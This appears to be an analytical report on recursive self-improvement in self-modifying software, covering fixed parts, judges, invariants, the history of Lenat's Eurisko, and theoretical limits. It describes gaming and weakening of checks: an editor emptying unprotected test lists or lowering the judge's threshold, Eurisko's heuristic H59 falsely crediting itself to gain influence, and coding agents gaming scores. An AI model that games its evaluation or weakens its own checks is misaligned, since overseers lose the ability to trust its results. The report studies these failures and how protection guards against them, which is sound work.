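# Constraints on recursive self-improvement in self-modifying software

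## Which parts of a self-modifying program stay fixed?

A self-modifying program changes its own instructions, or stored material that acts as instructions. Most such programs do not improve as a result. Some computer viruses, for example, scramble their own code so that scanners will not recognise them. This report is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which a program improves itself and then uses the improved version to find the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the later, more exact formulation, in which the system must get better at improving itself, not just at some task.

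No program rewrites all of itself at once. While one part changes, hardware executes instructions, some procedure chooses the new code, and a test usually decides whether to keep it. A *fixed part* is whatever is not overwritten during the run, or the series of rewrites, under discussion. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that can rewrite even the code that proposes its changes, but the paper acknowledges that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary". In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) asked whether some segments of a program, such as its encoded goals or the module that verifies changes, must stay the same across generations, like the stretches of DNA that many related species share.

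This question covers both what a program can keep through its rewrites, such as correctness, goals and safeguards, and what it can extend, such as speed, skill and knowledge. A fixed part can limit how far the program extends its abilities, guarantee that it keeps a certain property, do both, or do neither.

### Instructions in memory

Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1944, had no stored program. *The Modern History of Computing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how an operator set it up for each new task by changing its wiring with plugs and switches. The machine's own computations could not change these settings. Later designs stored instructions in the same memory as numbers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared this arrangement to a clerk working from a book of rules. In the machine, part of the memory replaces the book,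 and a separate unit, the control, fetches the instructions and carries them out in order.

In 1948, the Manchester mathematician Max Newman gave the Royal Society an example of an instruction made up of the four numbers 11, 13, 27, 4. It means add the contents of places 11 and 13 and put the sum in place 27. The 4 stands for "add", so replacing it with the number of another operation makes the machine perform that operation on the same places. John Mauchly, one of the designers of the early American computer ENIAC, had stated the consequence in a 1947 talk, quoted in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014): "one set of instructions can be used to modify another set of instructions."

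The University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers* describes the ability to modify instructions in memory as the benefit people saw at once in the new machines, and adds that programmers rarely use it now. System software still does, because anything that loads a program has to write instructions into memory.

A program that is forbidden to change its source code can still change what it does. For example, a program could sort lists of three numbers using a table of pairs of positions. Its source code only goes through the pairs in order, compares the items in each pair of positions, and swaps them if they are out of order. The table holds the pairs (1,2), (2,3), (1,2), which are enough to sort any three numbers. Without the last pair, the program turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, so it no longer sorts, even though its source code is the same. The source code treats the table as data, but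 the table is in effect a program that the source code interprets.

Turing asked how a machine's rules can change if they describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which hold only for a time, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the three-number sorter, the source code corresponds to the constitution and the table to ordinary law.

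### A program that rewrites its sorting code

Now take a larger program, which sorts lists of any length and tries out changes to its own code. Its *solver*, the component that does the task the system is for, starts with about the crudest method there is. For a list of n items it walks along the list n − 1 times, comparing neighbours:

```
repeat n − 1 times:
    for i from 1 to n − 1:
        if item i > item i+1, swap them
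```

The *editor* proposes changes, in this case new code for the solver. The *judge* accepts or rejects each proposal. It runs the proposed code on every ordering of the numbers 1 to k, for each k from one to ten, which makes 4,037,913 lists. It accepts the code if every list comes out in order and the total number of comparisons has fallen. The *interpreter* is the hardware or software that carries out all the program's instructions.

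There is also a *goal specification*, which states what counts as better. In this example, the goal is to sort any list with as few comparisons as possible. The specification need not be stored in the machine, and here it is only in the programmer's notes. The judge captures only part of it because it never tests lists of more than ten items.

An editor can be a simple routine that swaps and deletes lines, or it can use a trained neural network whose weights stay the same while the software around it changes. Such a network is called a *frozen model*, and the prompts, tools, tests and control code around it are called the *scaffold*. This arrangement is common among today's coding agents. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) represents the state of an agent after k steps as a pair (M, C_k), where only the code C has a step counter because the model M does not change.

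Here is one rewrite. After the first walk along the list the largest item has reached the end, after two walks the two largest have, and so on, so that later walks can stop sooner. The editor proposes:

```
for p from 1 to n − 1:
    for i from 1 to n − p:
        if item i > item i+1, swap them
```

For a list of ten items, the old code makes 9 × 9 = 81 comparisons and the new code makes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45. The judge runs the new code on its test lists and accepts it because every list comes out in order and the total number of comparisons is lower. The program then copies the new text over the old, and the version that runs from then on is the *successor*.

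This rewrite is correct for lists of every length, but the judge did not establish that. A judge is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement; *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls these properties reliability and non-conservatism. The sorting judge is neither sound nor complete. It would accept code that saves a few more comparisons on short lists but returns any list of more than ten items unchanged. If the editor instead kept the current method for short lists and added a much faster one for long lists, the judge would reject the improvement because the number of comparisons on its own lists would not fall.

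### What keeps a part fixed

So far the parts differ by role. They differ also in what stands in the way of changing them.

A part is *hardwired* if the program has no means of changing it. The sorter cannot alter the circuit that compares two numbers. John von Neumann's 1945 design for the EDVAC, ENIAC's successor, hardwired only part of each instruction. Haigh and colleagues explain that one of the 32 bits in each word of memory marked the word as program or data. Writing to a data word replaced all of it, but writing to an instruction replaced only the address inside it. A program could therefore change which numbers a subtraction used, but could not turn the subtraction into a jump. Programs needed to change addresses because the design offered no other way to end a loop. Later designs, including one from von Neumann's own group, dropped the restriction.

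A part is *protected* if a rule or mechanism forbids a change that would otherwise be possible. For example, the operating system might refuse all writes to the file that holds the sorter's judge. Turing's Constitution is also protected, because it can change only through a demanding procedure that it sets out. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its code and prompts under a written constitution, but may not delete or demote the constitution's first five principles. Such protection goes back at least to Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb.

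A part can also be *merely unchanged*, meaning that the editor could have proposed a change to it and the judge could have accepted one, but this has not happened. The line of code that reads in the list, for example, may be the same after a thousand rewrites for this reason alone.

A merely unchanged part gives no guarantee about the next rewrite, and a protected part is only as reliable as its protection. In the three-number sorter, if the file with the judge's source code is locked but the file with its test lists is not, the editor can empty the test without changing the judge. For the question of how far the program can improve, hardware limits are a greater concern than limits from merely unchanged parts, because the program may still lift the latter, while a hardware limit stays until somebody replaces the hardware.

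### Invariants and the trusted base

An *invariant* is a property that holds before and after every permitted change. In the sorter, one such property is that the current solver puts all 4,037,913 test lists in order. The original code does so, and any replacement must pass the same check, so the property holds after any number of rewrites. It does not guarantee that the program sorts every list. For example, it does not cover the two-item list 57, 3, because the judge does not run that list.

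The argument also assumes several things. The interpreter must run the same code the same way in use as under test. The judge's code must be correct and its file of lists intact. The routine that installs accepted code must install exactly the text that passed. A proposed solver is itself a program, so the judge must run it where the solver cannot access the judge. These make up the *trusted base*, the parts whose correctness a guarantee assumes but does not check. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that write mathematical proofs. Proof checking and scoring happen in a fixed "trusted runtime", and the agents rewrite only what is outside it.

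The sorter's trusted base excludes the editor. The invariant holds even if the editor proposes bad or malicious changes, provided that its proposals can reach the solver only through the judge.

The same fixed judge also limits which abilities the sorter can extend. Its score does not rise when the sorter handles long lists better, so any progress there comes by luck. The interpreter limits how many comparisons the program can make per second. Other limits come from outside the program. Ten different items can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 orders, which is too few. So no method that sorts by comparing pairs can guarantee to sort ten items in fewer than 22 comparisons, however much of itself the program rewrites. Yampolskiy makes a similar point with checkers, which researchers have solved completely,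 so play cannot improve any further.

### Rewriting the editor

The sorter as described improves itself, but not recursively. Even after a hundred accepted rewrites, the editor is no better at proposing the next one, because the rewrites improve only the sorting routine. The test for recursion in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system retains alters how it produces the next improvement. Self-modification is *recursive self-improvement* when earlier improvements make the system better at producing later ones.

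Let the editor's proposals, then, cover the editor's own code as well. Suppose that it used to alter lines at random, and that it now proposes to concentrate on whichever loop makes the most comparisons. A difficulty comes up at once. The judge scores sorting code, and an editor does not sort anything. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) offers a way to score it. Write J(L) for how well a solver L performs, and let P be a procedure that turns a starting solver L₀ into a better one within a fixed budget. The score of the procedure is then the score of what it produces:

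J(P) = J(P(L₀)).

One way to compare the old editor with the new one is to give each the same crude sorter and a hundred proposals for improving it. If the old editor gets the sorter down to 45 comparisons on a list of ten and the new one gets it down to 25, the new editor is better. The same paper describes a control for longer runs, which keeps the initial editor fixed while everything else improves. If the run with a revisable editor ends ahead of the control, revising the editor helped.

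Recursion can also arise indirectly. If the editor uses the solver to rank its own proposals, every faster solver makes the editor slightly faster too. Yampolskiy's example of such a loop is a program that optimises other programs for speed and is then run on its own source code. He supposes a gain of perhaps 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing. He would not count this as recursive self-improvement, because he reserves the term for systems whose gains continue to grow. The broader definition, which includes such loops, is more useful for studying limits because it leaves open how far the process goes.

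Whether a program is improving itself recursively also depends on what counts as the "self". If a programmer rewrites the editor between runs, the sorting program is not improving itself recursively, though the programmer and the program together may be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a system of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can improve recursively without any one program rewriting its own code.

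The sorter's invariant survives all this. Whatever the new editor proposes for the solver still has to pass the old judge.

### Rewriting the judge

Suppose finally that the editor may propose changes to the judge. One proposal raises the limit from ten items to eleven, which makes the test stricter. Another lowers it to three, which makes every later rewrite easier to get through. The solver may then fail on lists of four without anything in the program detecting it. Lowering the limit therefore removes the invariant, although no single sorting routine is at fault.

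Something has to choose between these two proposals, and the old judge can't, because it tests sorting code. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) argues that either the old criterion authorises its replacement, in which case the new one still rests on the old, or some further criterion does, in which case the designer must state what it is and how it relates to the old one. On this account, any definite guarantee is relative to a context that stays stable during the judgement. This is a weaker requirement than permanence, because the judge can change between decisions and after a year have nothing in common with the one the programmer wrote.

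For the sorter, the further criterion could be a simple rule that a new judge may add test lists but not drop any, and must still require every list to come out in order. Under this rule the judge can grow without limit and the original invariant still holds, because each judge in the series runs the original 4,037,913 lists. The fixed parts are now the rule and the code that enforces it.

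## Did protected code hold back Eurisko?

Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 and developed it at Stanford. He prevented the program from rewriting part of its code, and some people have blamed its limits on that protection.

Eurisko grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program for discovering mathematics. AM started with elementary ideas about sets and arrived at numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It used a fixed set of 243 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, to choose which ideas to pursue. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat argued that AM eventually failed because it moved into new fields, such as number theory, but could not find new heuristics to suit them. With Eurisko, he tried to make heuristics another field the program could explore.

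### Heuristics that change heuristics

Eurisko stored its knowledge in *units*, records of about half a page that each described one concept through named properties, or *slots*. One slot, Worth, held a score from 0 to 1000. In a war game with spaceships, the unit for energy guns began with a Worth of 500. The score fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make these guns useless.

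Each heuristic was also a unit. Some of its slots held conditions and others held actions, all written in the programming language Lisp. Its Worth reflected how useful it had been. Because heuristics had the same form as everything else in the system, one heuristic could examine, copy or alter another.

One of Lenat's examples shows recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. One of Eurisko's heuristics was to look for a more general version of any operator that had often succeeded. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so Eurisko made a variant of it, replacing the AND that joined several of its conditions with OR. The variant passed its first, rough test of relevance much more often than H12 did, but it was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of those that lasted was a rule against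 replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

### The heuristic that claimed credit

Another of Eurisko's early creations, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why at first, so he watched it run and found that whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The false credit also gave H59 more influence, since Eurisko gave priority to heuristics with a higher Worth when other considerations were equal. Researchers now report that coding agents game their scores in similar ways.

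Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent. Heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could alter any safeguard he added. In the end he set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

Lenat did not have to step in every time. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

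### The "protected kernel"

In an online discussion in February 2010, somebody asked why Eurisko had not improved itself recursively. A commenter blamed the "protected kernel" Lenat had given it, saying that the kernel was too weak to get the process going and that the heuristics never came close to being able to bypass it.

Protected code held Eurisko back only if Eurisko had code that it could not change, its further progress depended on that code, and it could have improved the code if Lenat had left it open.

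In his paper, Lenat confirms that the protected code existed and calls it small, but he does not list what it contained. It probably covered how Eurisko assigned credit, since H59 had exploited that.

Eurisko could apparently modify most of the machinery that chose and made its changes. It ran three nested loops, which picked a topic, then a task within that topic, then a heuristic to apply to the task. After each step it reviewed what had happened. Lenat stored these loops as units, like any other concept, so that the program could modify them. Russell Greiner, who worked with Lenat on the language they used to write Eurisko, explained in a draft, *Overview of EURISKO* (1981), that changing a single "<" to ">" would make the program start with its least interesting task instead of its most interesting one.

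The weakest part of the kernel claim is the assumption that Eurisko could have improved the protected code. Lenat had originally stored the control loops as units so that the program could rewrite them, but he reports that this "always resulted in bugs". He blamed an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning, among other things. The loops must have been open to change at the time for these bugs to occur. If Eurisko could not improve the control code it was free to rewrite, there is little reason to think it would have improved the protected code. H59 made the only change to the credit system that Lenat describes, and it made the system worse.

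The commenter's own account supports the same conclusion. If the heuristics never came close to getting past the kernel, the first question is why they were weak, and the kernel does not explain that.

Eurisko improved other parts of its code. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, which checks whether two expressions are the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, which checks whether they have the same content. Eurisko conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and tried exchanging the two in its own code. Most of these changes were useless or introduced bugs, but a few were improvements.

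According to Lenat, Eurisko succeeded in changing Lisp functions only when they had units describing them. About half of its own functions had such units. The rest were not protected, but Eurisko had no descriptions of them to work from. This lack of descriptions was probably a much larger obstacle than the small meta-level.

### Code in small pieces

Lenat's own explanation is based on the importance of these descriptions and concerns the form in which a program stores what it is trying to change. AM defined each mathematical concept in short Lisp code. For example, its definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, so small changes to the code often produced meaningful mathematics.

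Making random changes to AM's definitions stopped working as they grew from a couple of lines to half a page. When Lenat first tried the same method on heuristics, the results were terrible. Each heuristic then had just two main slots, IF and THEN. Many of those slots held more than a page of code, and a random change to that much code nearly always breaks it.

Over six years, Lenat divided the two slots into many specialised ones. For instance, he noticed that many heuristics printed something when they finished, so he created a slot for final printing and moved those commands into it. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. The old operators for combining and altering code then again produced a high proportion of useful heuristics.

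This is the best evidence in the paper about what limited Eurisko, because the operators stayed the same while the form of the code changed. It is not a controlled experiment, since the program changed in other ways over the same six years. Lenat also admits that his wider argument about which fields suit a discovery program is circular, because he drew his criteria from the same successes and failures he used them to explain. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown likewise gave representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories.

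Unlike AM, Eurisko could extend its own set of slots. When it designed computer chips, the slot that listed a device's parts sometimes grew to hundreds of entries, and Eurisko split it into separate slots for gates, wires and so on. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics and 7 were useful new kinds of slot. But it found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that these fields might have little left to find by such methods, or that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

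### How much of it was Lenat?

Eurisko's most famous success came in a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet within a fixed budget. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then varied the design, simulated battles between the variants, and used the results to write new design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

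This took 1,300 hours of computing. About every twelve hours, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and thought neither could have won without the other.

These percentages are impressions, not measurements. Lenat was doing part of the judging himself, and he writes that some of the flawed design rules he caught would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" before Eurisko corrected them. The record therefore shows how far Eurisko and Lenat got together. The program alone might have stalled much sooner, regardless of which code he had protected.

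Greiner's draft gives a similar picture of the earlier system, saying that users still made almost all significant changes to Eurisko and that the developers expected the program to take over this work soon. The draft's section on how Eurisko's introspection would lead to its improvement contains only a note to write it, and two years later Lenat was reporting bugs.

### Haase's argument for revising the search engine

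Kenneth Haase, at MIT, built a successor to Eurisko called Cyrano. He had spent some hours using Eurisko and written a prototype that copied much of its design. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) argued that any program of this kind must eventually revise its own search machinery. As the program forms new concepts, it has more combinations to explore, and most of them lead nowhere. The heuristics that pick out the promising ones depend on the field and on the stage the program has reached. If the heuristics stay the same while the concepts change, the search gets worse.

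According to both this and the kernel claim, a fixed part of the search will eventually stop progress, but Haase blames a different part for AM's failure. In a second paper with the same main title, Haase (1987) examined CANONIZE, the heuristic that took AM from lists to numbers. AM could test whether two lists were equal and whether they were the same size, and CANONIZE looked for a way to turn any two lists of the same size into equal lists. Replacing every item with the symbol T does this. The lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T), which can stand for the number three.

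Lenat named the resulting lists "numbers", and most of AM's best discoveries followed from them. But CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting their items. It could not work on the numbers it had helped create, and AM used it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program will get stuck unless the procedure that forms its concepts can also take those concepts as input.

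A fixed procedure can meet this requirement if it is general enough, and Haase designed Cyrano's procedure to be general enough. He still thought the program would have to revise its heuristics, because a procedure that can keep running may stop finding anything interesting.

Cyrano does not show whether such revision works in practice. The prototype reproduced about half of AM's reported performance, and the version built on these principles was unfinished when Haase described it. Eurisko could already revise its search engine, but it introduced bugs when it tried. Removing a restriction can let a program achieve more, but only if the program can revise itself well enough to benefit.

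### The recovered source code

For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check any of this, because he did not share Eurisko's code and later said he had kept no copy. After his death, an archive of Stanford's old computer files made his directories public. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding both programs there in November 2023. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has since published a version that runs on Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Lisp system Lenat used.

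Both accounts describe recovering and running the code, but neither identifies the protected meta-level. Nor has anyone reported the obvious experiment of running Eurisko with and without the protection, while nobody removes bad heuristics overnight. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained of a similar gap in the work on AM. He called AM a success because its behaviour was new and interesting, but a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

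Without such an experiment, the best-supported explanation is that Eurisko could make useful changes only to code that came in small, well-described pieces, and relied on Lenat to supply many of the descriptions and catch many of the mistakes. The protected code probably helped more than it hindered, because it stopped heuristics like H59 from awarding themselves credit. A more capable Eurisko might eventually have needed to change that code too.

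## Can a program that rewrites itself do more than one that does not?

Eurisko's difficulties were practical, so they don't settle whether a program that can change every part of its code could, in principle, do anything that a program with fixed code cannot. "More" can mean that a program solves problems the other never solves, that it solves the same problems faster, or that it contains more information. On an ordinary computer, rewriting adds nothing to what a program can compute, but it can make the program much faster. Rewriting adds almost no information without outside input, though a program can become far more capable without gaining much information.

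### The rule that never changes

Take the sorting program that rewrites its own code. Let s(t) be the entire contents of its memory at step t: the list it is working on, the text of its solver, editor and judge, and a counter for the next instruction. Let x(t) be anything that arrives from outside at that step, such as a new list. The next state of the memory is then

s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t)),

where F is the interpreter, the rule by which the machine carries out instructions. When the program replaces its solver, part of s changes, but F stays the same.

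It follows that for every self-modifying program, another program can do the same work without rewriting itself. For the sorter, this can be a simulator of the machine, a program that carries out F, with the sorter's initial memory as its data. The simulator's own text never changes, but its data go through the same states as the sorter's memory, so it sorts the same lists by the same methods and adopts the same successors at the same points.

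The simulator does not remove the changes. It moves them from code to data, like those to the table in the three-number sorter.

In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics, argued that no machine can change its own organisation, by which he meant the rule that turns its present state into its next one. If the rule depends on the current state, the real rule is a larger one that covers every state and stays the same. If an outside input selects the rule, the system is not organising itself, and counting the source of the input as part of the system only produces a larger fixed rule. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook that summarises this argument, expresses doubt that this is what most people mean by self-organisation.

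Fifteen years earlier, Ashby (1947) had asked in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* whether a strictly determinate machine could spontaneously change its internal organisation. According to the notebook, he showed that its organisation can appear to change if some variables hold one value for a while and then jump to another. The text of the sorter's solver behaves this way, staying the same through thousands of comparisons and then jumping when the program installs a replacement. Someone who could see only the lists would conclude that the machine's law had changed.

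Ashby's argument applies to everything that follows rules, including a student learning algebra, so we cannot use it to work out how far a system can improve. That depends on F. An ordinary computer's F is fixed, but it is also *universal*, meaning that with the right program and enough memory it can carry out any computation that any other computer can.

### Revising the improver

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) proves that repeated revision does not let a program do more, even if the program rewrites its editor, uses the new editor to rewrite the judge, and continues without end. Lu writes A for the source of answers that an agent may consult, and C(A) for the set of all yes-or-no problems that some program can decide with access to A. To decide a problem, a program must always stop and always give the right answer. The agent may change its solver,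 memory, training code, evaluator and improver, provided that a computer with access to A could carry out each change.

The proof uses the simulator again. One fixed program starts from the agent's initial state, carries out the changes one at a time, and gives the agent's answer when the agent stops. If the agent decides a problem, this fixed program does too, so the problem is in C(A). This holds for any number of revisions, even if they change the improver.

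The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. By Lu's theorem, a program cannot gain this ability by rewriting itself.

Lu argues that even if an agent writes a new, very simple solver for each case instead of using one solver for everything, choosing the solver is still part of the computation. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. But a method that always picked the right program for questions about halting would solve the halting problem.

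A program can do more if it does not have to signal when its answer is final. It can first answer that a given program never halts, then run that program and change the answer if the program halts. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but a user who sees "never halts" cannot tell whether it will change. A fixed program a few lines long can do this, so the gain comes from allowing the answer to change, not from self-modification.

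The agent can decide new problems if it gains access to answers that no program could compute from A. In Lu's example, an agent only forwards questions to such a source, so its abilities grow while its code stays the same. A fixed, finite store of answers is not enough, because a program could have contained it from the start. A frozen language model with deterministic settings and a time limit on each query is not enough either, because an ordinary program can compute its output.

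### When the interpreter is weak

On an interpreter that is not universal, a program that modifies itself can do more than one that does not. Suppose each instruction of a machine can name only one fixed place in memory, as in "add the number in place 100 to the total". A program of fifty such instructions that never changes them can read at most fifty places, so it cannot add up a thousand numbers stored in separate places. A program that raises the address in its own "add" instruction by one each time round a loop can add up a list of any length. The EDVAC design allowed this kind of change.

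Most later machines have *indirect addressing*, in which an instruction can refer to "the place whose address is in place 5". The program can then change the number in place 5 instead of changing its instructions, so self-modification no longer has any advantage for this task.

Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, studied a still weaker kind of program called a *Ianov schema*, which is a flowchart of operations and yes-or-no tests. The theory describes only the order in which the operations occur, not what they do. The flowchart has no memory of its own except the current position in it.

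Reiter added instructions that could replace the operation in another instruction or change the destination of a jump. He proved that these additions produce no new sequences of operations and tests. If the program cannot grow, only finitely many versions of it are possible. A designer can therefore draw a separate copy of the flowchart for each version and replace every rewrite with a jump to the right copy. The fixed flowchart may be much larger. If ten instructions can each have two contents, the flowchart may need a copy of each step for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

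A program that can grow can do things an ordinary flowchart cannot. In an example from Reiter, a program repeatedly carries out a test q. Each time the result is yes, the program adds another copy of operation A to its own code. When the result is no, it runs all the copies and halts. After n − 1 yeses it therefore performs A exactly n times, however large n is. An ordinary flowchart would have to record the number of yeses, and it has only finitely many positions to record it with.

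The growing program uses the length of its code as a counter. On an ordinary computer, a fixed program could keep the count in a variable, so the growing program has no advantage. Reiter says that no form of self-modification can enlarge the class of computable functions.

### Gains in speed

Yampolskiy offers an informal proof that self-improvement is impossible, arguing that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as the new one. This is true if time does not matter, because the old agent could produce the new one and let it do the work. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, an online discussion of a similar argument, includes the reply that the new machine, once built, can run much faster than a simulation of it.

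The sorter illustrates why a program should keep an improvement, since otherwise it would have to repeat the search every time. To test the first rewrite, the judge runs the new code on all 4,037,913 lists, which takes about 178 million comparisons. Each ten-item list then needs 36 fewer comparisons, so the total saving matches the comparisons used in the test after about five million such lists. For lists of a thousand items, the saving is 498,501 comparisons each, and 357 lists are enough.

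These savings can continue indefinitely without making any new problem solvable. In an example from Lu, an agent builds a growing table of answers to a problem it can already solve, and uses a slower general method for questions outside the table. The range of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit, but everything it does stays within the same C(A).

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a fixed program that, on large enough inputs, does not fall far behind one that keeps finding better methods. A problem is well-defined in Hutter's sense if its solutions have formal proofs of correctness and provable time bounds that are quick to compute, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains.

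Hutter's program, M, starts with a known program for the problem, which may be slow, and divides its time among three activities:

- M spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs in a formal system, in order of length. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same answers as the original and takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x.
- Another 10% goes to calculating these time bounds for the current input.
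- In the remaining 80%, M runs whichever program currently has the lowest bound, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it finishes.

Hutter proves that, for every such program p,

time_M(x) ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_{t_p}(x) + c_p.

Here time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to compute the bound itself, and is often very small. The constants c_p and d_p depend on p but not on x, so for large inputs M is usually at most about five times slower than the best program with a proof. M never changes its own code but keeps the best program found so far in a variable, so the improvement is again in the data.

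Hutter's example is multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns. The standard method takes about 2n³ operations, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes a constant times n^2.81. If M starts with only the standard method, its running time still grows no faster than Strassen's for large n. If a provably faster method exists that nobody has discovered, M's running time grows no faster than that method's either.

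### The size of Hutter's constants

The trouble is the size of c_p, which is roughly 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits, multiplied by further large factors. A proof of 1,000 bits is about as long as 125 characters of text, which is very short for a proof about a program. Even for a proof that short, c_p is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶ steps.

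On any input a real computer could handle, M would almost certainly find no useful proof in time. It would just run the original program, doubling the limit and restarting it until it finished, which can take five times as long as running it directly. Hutter acknowledges that the size of c_p somewhat spoils M's practical use.

Hutter's theorem does not rule out a rewrite that makes a program a million times faster on every input people care about, because the theorem guarantees so little about inputs of that size. Hutter also suggests ways to reduce M's running time. The search for proofs does not depend on the input, so M could save its progress and continue from there next time. A better theorem prover could replace the search through all possible proofs. A program might make such a replacement itself, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's later design, the Gödel machine.

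The theorem also covers only programs that M can prove correct. Manuel Blum showed in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of ever faster ones. The restriction to provably correct programs lets M avoid this difficulty. A program cannot overcome the difficulty by rewriting itself, because working through the whole series would mean computing it, and the series is not computable.

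A fast program does not have to be long, either. Hutter proves that adding a fixed number of instructions to the shortest program provably equivalent to the original gives a program that meets the same kind of time bound as M. The amount of information in a program is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can be.

### How much information can a closed program gain?

The usual measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a piece of text x. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because listing them is usually the shortest way to describe them. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

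Now consider a closed, deterministic program, one that receives no input and makes no random choices. Let P₀ be the original version and Pₙ the version after n rewrites. Anyone who has P₀ and the number n can recover Pₙ by running P₀ through n rewrites and copying out the result. A complete description of Pₙ therefore needs only a description of P₀, a description of n, and a fixed set of instructions for doing this. Hence

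K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + K(n) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for the length of the fixed instructions. The descriptions must also mark where they end, so that a computer can tell P₀ from n.

After a billion rewrites, writing n in binary takes 30 bits, and marking where it ends takes about 8 more. The program can therefore have gained at most about 40 bits (the size of five characters of text), plus the constant. This bound applies even if the successor fills a gigabyte of memory and looks nothing like the original.

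Yampolskiy mentions an argument for a stronger limit, that a machine cannot output a machine more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample, quoted by McCabe (2008) in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*: a machine that copies itself but adds one to a model number stored in each copy. This machine has infinitely many different descendants. Only finitely many machines have a complexity below any given level, so some descendants must be more complex than the original. The increase is the information in the model number, which the term K(n) allows.

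The programmer Matt Mahoney proved a version of the bound for recursive self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked for a model in which agents improve themselves without outside information on how to do it. Three months later, in *Re: A model of RSI*, he announced a draft paper and a self-improving program that he called "(rather trivial)".

In Mahoney's model, as Yampolskiy describes it, each program outputs a successor on request, and the successor is better at reaching a fixed numerical goal. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This agrees with the general bound, because K(P₀) is a constant and K(n) grows roughly like log n. Yampolskiy concluded that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

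### Input, randomness and skill

That conclusion depends on the program's being closed. If it receives inputs, their information can also end up in the program, and the bound becomes

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + K(x₁, …, xₙ) + K(n) + O(1).

Even a little feedback from outside the program makes a large difference. Someone who answers yes or no to each of a billion proposals can give the program up to a billion bits of information, or 125 megabytes. The same answers from a fixed judge inside the program would add nothing to the bound, because rerunning the program reproduces them. Lenat provided outside feedback to Eurisko when he reviewed its results every twelve hours.

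Random choices can also add information, but it may be useless. A program that appends a million coin flips to its own code as a comment will almost certainly gain about a million bits of complexity but run exactly as before. A pseudorandom generator inside the program would not add this complexity, because it produces its random-looking numbers by a fixed rule.

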